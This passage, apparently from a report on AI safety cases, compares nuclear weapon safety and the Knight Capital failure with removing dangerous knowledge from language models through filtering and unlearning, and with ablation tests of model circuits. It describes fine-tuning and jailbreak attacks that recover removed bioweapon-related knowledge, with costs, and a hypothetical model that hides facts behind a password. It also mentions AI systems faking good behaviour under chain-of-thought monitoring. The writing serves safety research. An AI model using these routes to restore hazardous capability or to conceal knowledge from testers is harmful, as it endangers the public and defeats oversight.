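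Brewer recommends that engineers work from the inside out to find routes they might otherwise miss. They start with the simplest arrangement of parts that could be hazardous and list every kind of energy that could set it off. Then they add the next part and repeat the analysis until they have covered the whole weapon. The search follows the weapon's structure, so engineers do not have to imagine every possible accident.

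### Claiming one in a million without a million tests

In 1968 Carl Walske, a US defence official, limited the acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Weapon designers have followed essentially the same limits since.

Here too, testing alone is not enough. Brewer estimates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence (0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5) that one safety subsystem fails at most once in 1,000 times, and only for one set of conditions. The same confidence in a failure rate of one in a million would take about 700,000 tests. Wolfgang points out that this would require far more parts than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons.

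Sandia instead uses three subsystems and claims a failure chance of one in 1,000 for each. Multiplying the three chances gives one in a billion for normal conditions. For an accident, the engineers assume one subsystem has failed and multiply the chances for the other two, which gives one in a million.

The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Suppose one accident in 100,000 would defeat both remaining subsystems at once, perhaps because they contain the same metal. The total chance of failure would be about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit, even if each subsystem met its own target. Designers try to prevent such shared failures by using different materials, kinds of energy and design teams. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as weapons become more complex.

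In a long fire, the heat may defeat both strong links, so multiplying their figures no longer helps, and Wolfgang assigns the whole one-in-a-million claim to the weak link. The claim rests on three physical premises: the weak link's material fails at a known temperature, the weak link gets that hot before the strong links fail, and the weapon cannot work without the weak link. Engineers can check these premises with computer models and a limited number of tests. A record of past crashes is weaker evidence because the next crash may be different.

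Brewer acknowledges that engineers "assert" the numbers based on physics, design, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. A separate department at Sandia, with its own funding, challenges their assertions. The argument covers only weapons with the features described. According to Weaver, only half of the US stockpile had those features in 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended them.

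### Deleted, deactivated and unused code

Software engineers cannot rely on a physical property, such as a melting point, to keep code from running. Code that nobody has used for years will still run if another part of the program calls it. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, therefore treats code that people only believe to be unreachable as a remaining risk.

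Such code accumulates easily when engineers reuse software from an earlier mission and inherit functions the new one does not need. They may also leave in a test command that deliberately puts errors into a spacecraft's memory. Engineers only have to test the functions a mission requires, so they may not know how the leftover code would behave.

Deleted code is no longer in the program. Deactivated code is kept in the program on purpose, often because another version of the product uses it, and something is supposed to stop it from running in this one. Other unused code has no current purpose, and sometimes it does not run only because nothing calls it. The terms vary. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats dead and dormant code as the same thing, whereas NASA's *Code Coverage Measurements* separates dead from deactivated code. The table compares this guidance with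 DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software.

| State of the code | NASA guidance | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Check before deleting it that no other process uses it | Analyse the effects of the deletion and repeat tests where necessary |
| Deactivated | Explain why it is untested, and consider how to keep it from running by accident | Show by analysis and testing that it cannot run by accident; if some approved configurations use it, test it in those |
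| Merely unused | Remove it if possible; otherwise analyse the risk and justify keeping it | Remove it |

Deleting code does not always make a program safer. NASA's examples of unreachable code include checks that reject invalid inputs which the rest of the program never supplies. If a programmer deletes these checks and a later change introduces an invalid input, the program will not reject it.

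Aircraft software also relies on isolation. Engineers divide a computer into partitions so that a fault in one program cannot disturb another. DO-178B, the previous version of the software standard, called for breaches between partitions to be "prevented or isolated". Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the new version, DO-178C, omits "or isolated" because those words made a breach sound acceptable.

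### Tracing code and measuring coverage

Developers use tracing to show that all the code in a program has a known purpose. They link each requirement for the aircraft to more detailed software requirements, and link those to the code and the tests. If no requirement leads to a piece of code, the developers have to explain why it is there.

They then measure coverage by running the tests and recording which code executes. NASA gives four possible explanations for code that did not run: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the code is dead, or the code is deactivated. Measuring coverage therefore helps them complete a list of the software's parts, like the parts list for the oven.

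Some coverage measures are stricter than others. Suppose a program cuts the oven's power if the door is open or the user has pressed a stop button. *Statement coverage* requires only that the tests execute the instruction to cut the power, so one test with the door open is enough. *Decision coverage* also requires a test in which the power stays on. *Modified condition/decision coverage* requires tests showing that the door and the button can each change the result on their own. DO-178C sorts software into levels by how badly a failure could affect the aircraft, and requires the third measure only at the most critical level.

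Even full coverage does not show that the code works in every situation. The instruction to cut the power might work in every test but fail if the door opens while the program is restarting. Coverage also cannot reveal a hazard if nobody has written a requirement to prevent it. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) rewrote DO-178C as a structured argument and found that it depends heavily on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the whole system. They also found few explanations of why meeting the standard's objectives is enough.

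### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after old code started running again. The US stock market regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) traces the failure over nine years. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order.

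- **2003:** Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- **2005:** Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
- **July 2012:** Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes/no setting, that had once activated it. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
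- **1 August 2012:** Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent millions of orders to fill just 212 customer orders. It made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight's staff tried to stop the orders by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

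These runaway orders required three conditions: Power Peg was on a server, the flag was on, and the counter was missing. After 2003, Knight in effect relied on the flag staying off, and the persistence premise failed when Knight reused the flag. Knight had meant to delete Power Peg by then, but the deletion missed a server, so the effectiveness premise failed too. The necessity premise held, since the seven servers without Power Peg worked correctly until Knight's staff put the old code back into use. The 2005 change had already met one of the three conditions, but nobody noticed because Power Peg wasn't running.

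The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the failure, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. DO-178C addresses this kind of installation error through "load control", in which developers ensure that only authorised versions are in use and know which version each aircraft system has.

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011, but its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering how the router itself might malfunction. Such a review can support the premise that each control is effective, but it cannot show that the controls cover every route. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

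### Removing a hazard before guarding against it

Knight could have deleted Power Peg in 2003, when the firm no longer needed it. From the 1970s onwards, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz made the general case for this approach, arguing that designers of chemical plants should try to remove a hazard before adding equipment to protect people from it. If a plant uses a harmless solvent instead of a flammable one, a broken alarm or a stuck valve matters much less. Engineers call this approach inherently safer design.

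Brewer ranks safety features in a similar order. Inherent safety is best, followed by passive features such as a physical barrier. Active features such as an air bag come last because they have to act at the right moment.

Removal is harder to justify when the part is useful. The designers of sealed nuclear weapons gave up the inherent safety of a separate core partly because the military wanted weapons that were ready to use. Removal can also move a risk elsewhere. For example, a chemical plant that stores less of a toxic substance may need more frequent deliveries by road.

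### What engineers need to know about the part

Brewer lists five properties of a predictable safety feature: engineers can identify its critical parameters, analyse it, test it, produce it consistently and verify that it meets its requirements. The weak link in Donnell's example fits this description because it is a separate capacitor with a known function, and it fails in a fire for known physical reasons.

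Code has no physical properties such as a melting point, but a programmer can read it to learn what it does. Power Peg's purpose was known. A programmer who had read its code in 2005 could have seen that moving the counter would leave Power Peg unable to stop, but Knight did not use this information.

An engineer who does not know where a part begins and ends cannot be sure they have removed all of it. If the part's function is unknown, the engineer cannot tell what else will stop working or whether another part can do the same job. If nobody can explain how the part works, the safety case has to rely on tests alone.

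## Removing a capability from a trained model

Knight Capital could have deleted Power Peg because its programmers knew which code it was. A developer can't delete a language model's knowledge of dangerous viruses in the same way, because that knowledge is stored in weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Developers instead use data filtering or unlearning. *Data filtering* leaves material on a subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it loses what it has learned about the subject. Some researchers also train models to keep a capability in a separate part that they can remove later.

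### Filtering before training and unlearning after it

To filter training data, the developer chooses a subject to exclude and collects examples of text about it. A classifier, a small model trained on those examples, scores every document in the data, and the developer discards those that score above a chosen limit. The developer then pre-trains the model on the rest. The developer does not learn whether the filter worked until the model is finished, and correcting a bad filter means training again from the beginning.

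Unlearning needs a *forget set* of text on the subject to remove and a *retain set* of text on things the model should still know. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set, the opposite of what pre-training does. Ordinary training on the retain set limits the damage to the model's other knowledge. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the internal values that the model computes when it processes text from the forget set and tries to keep all other values unchanged. Developers can apply either method to an existing model without repeating pre-training.

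In a safety case, unlearning would support the control argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. Its premises are that a catastrophe requires certain facts (necessity), that the model no longer has them (effectiveness), and that the developer will notice and erase them if they come back (persistence). Filtering the training data would support the same argument with a stronger effectiveness premise, because a model cannot output facts it never learned. It might even support an inability argument, which has to hold after the developer publishes the weights.

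The first step is doubtful with either method because, as Clymer and colleagues pointed out, an AI system might not need special facts to get around its safeguards. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger suggests removing not only virology but also facts about the AI company and its staff, known types of software vulnerability, known persuasion strategies, and descriptions of how an AI system might fake good behaviour. He thinks a model would find virology and the facts about its own situation very hard to rediscover. It could probably rediscover many of the others given enough time to think, so removing those helps mainly when somebody also monitors its chain of thought.

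### Telling removal from suppression

Researchers have usually tested unlearning by asking the model questions about the forget set. A model that answers wrongly may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact and fail to produce it. The difference matters to a safety case because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) or a little fine-tuning can bring out a suppressed fact.

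Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with the example of the World Health Organization, founded in 1948. Imagine that the true year had been 1949, and that the developer had trained the model and then unlearned the fact in the same way. If the final weights would not differ in any predictable way, they carry no information about the year. In symbols, removal requires

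I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so they estimate it with a relearning test:

1. Collect facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
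2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Ask about the remaining fifth.

Suppose a boy claims to have forgotten all 25 of his classmates' telephone numbers. You remind him of 20, and he recites the other five. He must have remembered those five all along, because the 20 numbers could not have told him the rest. Similarly, if the model answers correctly in step 4, the information must have come from its weights, because the fine-tuning did not supply it. The unlearning method had therefore suppressed the information without removing it, and the fine-tuning undid the suppression.

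Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for the final questions. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events, a general knowledge test and a set of questions related to weapons. They tried gradient ascent, RMU and training on wrong answers, and considered settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. With every method, the fine-tuned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

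This ratio counts correct guesses. If the original model answered 60% of four-option questions correctly, a model with no knowledge would still get 25% right by guessing, and its ratio would be 42%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing back to the original score. Most of the information was still there even after correcting for guessing.

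The researchers also fine-tuned the model on invented names and birth years, then applied unlearning to remove them. Unlearning could look more thorough on facts taught this way than it is on facts from pre-training, so a developer who tests it on planted facts may overestimate how well it removes hazardous knowledge.

One reader of Roger's post objected that the test might be too harsh. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a gap so distinctive that the model could recover the rest from a few facts about the books. A reply pointed out that an attacker could exploit such a gap too. The objection is also weaker for unrelated dates, because knowing some of them does not help the model infer the others.

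Failing to recover the facts is weaker evidence than recovering them, because the fine-tuning may have been inadequate or the developer may have used a method designed to withstand it. Roger describes a worst case in which a model recalls the dangerous facts only when a prompt contains a password. The facts would still be in the weights, but testers would conclude that they were gone. He considers this unlikely for now because every method he knew of for making models resist fine-tuning failed when testers changed the settings. A safety case that relies on a relearning test should therefore document how hard the testers tried and which settings they varied.

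### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

Models trained on filtered data need a different test. A model that never saw the excluded text has no hidden capability for fine-tuning to uncover, so testers give it the excluded material and measure how much it needs to catch up with an unfiltered model. A model that catches up has learned the subject afresh, so the result measures how much material it takes to add the capability and does not show that the model had it before.

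In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. They used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

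*Deep Ignorance* tested models trained on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. It used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions whose answers are harmless in themselves but related to such weapons. Because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, the paper dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

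They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text on the excluded subject, in about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. In earlier work, safeguards that developers had added after pre-training failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout. The 10,000 steps are the length of the attack, which was two passes through the documents, and not a measured point at which the resistance failed.

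O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount of fine-tuning. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be the greater obstacle, because making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they think collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They do not know how good the material has to be, so a cheaper, messier collection might work nearly as well.

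### Finer filters and active suppression

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard an article that contains one unwanted paragraph or keep the article with that paragraph in it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's capability in the neighbouring subject of biology. One variant kept the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

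The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Replacing medical tokens in the training data with placeholders left the largest model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens also reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

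The classifier's labels disagreed with the reference labels for about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding more text, including much that is harmless, but the model then does somewhat worse at everything.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine, and added unlearning to pre-training. They removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed data, to make the model worse at predicting medical text while it was still learning from everything else. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.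 The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training (DETER) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

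At the largest size, the DETER model needed 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens, over 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone but only 0.010% of the tokens used in its pre-training. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, and at 2026 chip rental prices, that much fine-tuning costs about four cents, compared with about a fifth of a cent after filtering alone. An attacker would also pay for trial runs to find good settings, but every method in the table failed within the attack.

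The 0.10 million tokens in the table are far fewer than the 305 million that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, probably in large part because the two figures rely on different measures. A model can get better at predicting PubMed text by picking up how medical papers are written, without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi found some sign of this. The DETER models matched the unfiltered ones on PubMed text early in the attack, but still did worse on medical questions at the end than the models with filtering alone. The number of tokens needed for recovery therefore means little unless the safety case also specifies what the model recovered.

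Small differences in set-up also affect the results. In the table, token filtering takes about twice as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering at the largest size. The factor is almost nine when calculated from Rathi and Radford's figures for their 1.8-billion-weight models.

### When the excluded data is public

Developers already filter training data as a safeguard for protein and genome models, many of which anyone can download. A protein language model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns by predicting hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the training data.

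The filtered models became worse at filling in missing letters in viral protein sequences but barely changed on other proteins. The larger ones also became worse at predicting how a mutation affects a viral protein. The effect varied between viral families. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss at filling in letters, and filtering had almost no effect on the mutation tests for several other families. A safety case that cites an average score could conceal this variation, and the filter might have hardly affected the family that matters to an attacker.

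Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored performance almost entirely. For the largest model, the computing cost between $47 and $79. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the data because most of it is public. They also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the data is to obtain, and viral protein data is fairly easy to obtain.

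### From small models to large ones

The largest model in any of these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion weights, whereas the system in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case has a trillion, about 145 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. None of their models had learned to follow instructions.

Some trends with model size are encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that filtering hurts larger models more on the excluded subject, as did Maiwald and colleagues. In the protein models, the computing needed to recover the capability rose from less than 0.5 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) at 150 million weights to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion. DETER's advantage also grew with size, although the largest model used different settings.

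Other trends point the opposite way. Relative to pre-training compute, Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, while the protein models needed more. In the table above, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering falls slightly as the models grow. Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering may work better up to some size and worse beyond it, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through. Nobody can settle this by extrapolating from models of this size, and Roger notes that a developer who filters has to get the filtering right on the first large training run.

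### How unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning generally worked less well than filtering in the experiments that compared them. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion weights, which then predicted medical text far worse than the filtered models did. During fine-tuning, however, it regained the original level with a thirteenth as many tokens as the model with placeholders needed, and most of the improvement came almost immediately. Comparing scores only before fine-tuning would therefore have favoured RMU, even though it was the weaker safeguard.

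The knowledge can return even if nobody is trying to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with one treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text. They fine-tuned both kinds on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biological weapons. The filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions did not change, but circuit breaking rapidly stopped working. A customer could therefore make a safety case's persistence premise false by accident, for instance by fine-tuning the model on company manuals.

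Developers can try to check whether a model still holds the knowledge by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the answer from the model's internal values. According to Deeb and Roger, probes on models treated with RMU do not reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. A probe examines only the values the model computes for one prompt, so it may miss information in the weights that the prompt did not call up.

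Probes can also overestimate a model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered ones, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models may have separated familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which takes no medical knowledge. A high probe score may therefore show only that the model recognises the subject, and a low score does not show that the knowledge is gone.

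O'Brien and colleagues also altered the internal values directly to push the models towards correct answers. This raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the version where the models rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the alterations gave the models better ways of guessing between options. On the multiple-choice test alone, the higher scores would have looked like evidence of hidden knowledge that the filtered models probably never had.

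### Using knowledge that training did not supply

Even with a perfect filter, a safety case must still defend the necessity premise, because the model could get the missing information through the search tool in the earlier fault tree. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either safeguard alone. Fine-tuning combined with the summaries still overcame the safeguards in every model they tested.

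They point out that a model adds little if the user could have run the same search. This is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may find the right papers and not understand them, and a model that reads them and explains the difficult step has helped. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts.

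Models can also pick up a capability from seemingly unrelated material. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase. Their classifier detects text *about* medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine, and they acknowledge that it could therefore miss influential passages.

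The protein models give the clearest measurement of such transfer. With a filter that removed all viral proteins but kept their non-viral relatives, models still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they got larger, improving 36% as much as unfiltered models did. In a separate experiment, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another, whose proteins had no close relatives in the fine-tuning data. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one did not fully catch up. Even so, a filter cannot withhold the general rules of protein chemistry, which also apply to viruses, without making the model useless.

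Roger argues from cases like this, without experimental evidence, that removal has two limits. First, it cannot stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose. A model that can help a student with a hacking exercise can also help a criminal with a similar break-in. Second, it cannot stop a model from rediscovering what the developer removed, and Roger expects this to apply to more and more knowledge as models become more capable.

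Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. In other researchers' experiments, models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without such documents. If they are right, filtering will do little to support a safety case whose hazard is manipulation or a willingness to deceive.

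### What a recovery cost can support

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured how far a removed capability came back after a certain amount of effort. A safety case can use such results, but its claim has to be about how much effort it takes to recover the capability. Safes are rated in this way. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack by testers with common tools, and a buyer then has to decide whether a guard will arrive within that time.

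For a filtered model, the corresponding claim might be "An outsider with the weights, $10,000 and no specialist data cannot raise the model's score on this test above 40%." The results in *Deep Ignorance* give some support to such a claim, because the specialist data might cost more than the whole budget. They do not support the same claim about a well-funded group or a virologist with a good collection of papers. Someone with such a collection already has many of the facts, so the safety case should also cover how much a restored model would add to what that person could do alone.

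The measured cost is that of the best attack the testers found. Someone else may find a cheaper one, so the measured cost can overestimate what an attacker must pay but cannot underestimate it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this about their own attacks, and Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of attack. A developer should therefore require a wide margin between the measured cost and the attacker's assumed budget, and lower the cost estimate as computing becomes cheaper and more data becomes public.

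The effort needed to recover a removed capability supports a stronger argument when the weights are private. An outsider then has to steal them or persuade the company to fine-tune the model, and the company can refuse, or repeat the relearning test after each update. Several researchers have argued that a model which withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal mechanisms for the harmful behaviour. On this view, a capability that is difficult to recover is also evidence for an inability argument. The strength of this evidence is limited by the length and variety of the attacks tested.

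Once a developer has published a model's weights, the relevant attacker is the most capable person willing to share a restored version. That person has to recover the removed capability only once, and can then upload the model for everyone else to download for free.

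## Testing which parts of a trained model a behaviour depends on

Developers can use data filtering or unlearning to target a subject without knowing where in the model the knowledge is stored. Another approach is to find the parts of the model that produce a dangerous behaviour and disable them. The safety case then needs evidence that the behaviour depends on those parts. Researchers can collect this evidence quickly, because they can change any value inside a model and run the same input again, but the results are easy to misread.

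### Disabling a part, or keeping only that part

To test whether part of a model is necessary for a behaviour, researchers disable that part (*ablation*) and see whether the behaviour stops. To test whether the part is sufficient, they disable everything else, or activate the part where it would normally be inactive, and see whether the behaviour appears.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied both tests to the smallest version of GPT-2. They gave it unfinished sentences in which one of two people hands something to the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are small units that copy information from earlier words to the current position. Each head adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into a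 score for every possible next word. On average, the right name scored 3.56 points higher than the wrong one, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

Wang and colleagues traced this lead to a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts that together produce a behaviour. Of the circuit's 26 heads, some detect that one name occurs twice, some steer attention away from that name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The model kept 87% of the lead when all heads outside the circuit were disabled.

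The 26 heads are sufficient only in a limited sense, because the researchers left the model's other layers, which process each word position separately, running when they tested the heads. When they disabled all but the first of those layers, the model could no longer do the task. In Mackie's terms, the heads are part of a sufficient condition, and the rest of that condition is easy to overlook because it was still running during the test of the heads.

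A good score on this test does not show that the researchers have found the right circuit either. A smaller circuit, which omitted several kinds of head that affect the task, came within 0.1 points of the full model's lead, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which they disabled the same heads in the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting leads. Disabling randomly chosen heads left the two leads close together, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging choice of heads, the leads differed by up to 3.09 points, almost as much as the original lead.

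### What replaces the disabled part

A researcher who removes an attention head has to replace its output with some other value, because later layers take that output as input. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zeros, *mean ablation* with the head's average output over a set of texts, and *resample ablation* with the head's output on a different text.

Setting a head's output to zero may disrupt later parts of the model that rely on its usual output, much as a disconnected fuel gauge that reads zero makes a driver think the tank is empty. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, so they used average outputs instead. They computed these averages on similar sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would still have carried the information that one name was repeated.

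The choice between zeros and averages can even reverse a result. Erramilli repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with both in *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), testing the three main heads that copy the right name and two "negative" heads that push down names that other heads have copied. The table shows how disabling these heads changed the right name's lead. The zero-ablation figure for the main heads is derived from the other figures Erramilli reports.

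| Heads disabled | Replaced with averages | Replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | −0.304 | +0.115 |
| Two negative heads | +2.270 | +2.335 |
| All five | +0.136 | +0.769 |
| All five, if the separate effects simply added up | +1.966 | +2.450 |

Replacing the main heads' outputs with averages makes the heads appear to help the model a little, while replacing them with zeros makes them appear to hinder it slightly, even though they copy the correct answer. A safety case that cites an ablation result should therefore state what replaced the ablated part, and preferably show that the result holds for more than one replacement.

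Erramilli gives a clearer example of how setting parts of a model to zero can mislead, using a small model compiled from a known program. The program checks whether the letter A comes directly before B, and the model records the answer in two places, one for "true" and one for "false". Normally exactly one of them is active. Setting both to zero put the model in a state that never otherwise occurs, and its output then predicted the right answer less accurately than a constant guess. Someone who did not know the program might conclude that the model has a mechanism for getting the answer wrong.

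The result also depends on the inputs. Wang and colleagues built all their sentences from 15 templates. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name as well, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name. Their account of the circuit had suggested this weakness, but they say they do not fully understand what the heads do in the new sentences. A claim that a behaviour depends on certain heads therefore holds only for the kinds of text researchers have tested. Users who ask a model for a harmful protocol will phrase their requests in ways the testers never tried.

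### Other parts take over

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they disabled all three main copying heads together, but the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, had begun to copy the correct name instead. They picked out the eight most influential of these and called them backup heads.

Erramilli's measurements show how such backups mislead a researcher who disables one group of heads at a time. On the original sentence template, disabling the main heads reduced the lead by 0.463, and disabling the backup heads reduced it by 0.350. Disabling both groups reduced it by 1.869, more than twice the 0.813 expected if the two effects were independent. Each group looks fairly unimportant as long as the other one works, just as removing a model's stored knowledge looks ineffective while the model still has a search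 tool.

Disabling heads in combination would reveal the backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Larger models have far more heads, and researchers may also want to test units smaller than heads.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in a larger model, from Google DeepMind, with 7 billion weights. They disabled one layer of attention heads at a time as the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a particular athlete played. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Some of this recovery came from another attention layer that took over, and the rest came from later layers that normally push down the leading answer and now pushed it down less.

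Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because they found backups in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself may sometimes damage parts of a network, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

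Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared how much a head contributes directly to the score of the correct next word with how much the score changes after ablation:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. For some words, the model did better without the head.

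Possibly 30% of the repair came from the way the model rescales its running total. Before converting the total into scores, the model divides it by a measure of the total's size. Disabling a head usually makes the total smaller, so the other parts' contributions are divided by a smaller number and come out larger. Rushing and Nanda illustrated this with one head in a model with 160 million weights, on the words where that head mattered most. The division enlarged the remaining contributions on 91% of those words under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This effect may also help explain why zeroing the main heads in Erramilli's experiment appeared to improve the model.

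If a behaviour survives ablation, the ablated part was not necessary for it, so it makes little difference to a safety case whether a backup head or a division preserved the behaviour. The distinction does matter to an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour, because disabling backup heads will not remove an effect that comes from the division.

### One part with several functions

Even when disabling a part stops a behaviour, other behaviours may depend on that part too. Wang and colleagues found two induction heads in their circuit. Researchers had first described induction heads as a way for models to continue a repeated pattern of words, but in this circuit they help to signal where the repeated name first appeared. A developer who disabled them to stop one behaviour would probably damage the other.

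Neurons, which are smaller units than heads, have the same problem. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so a single neuron belongs to the patterns for several concepts.

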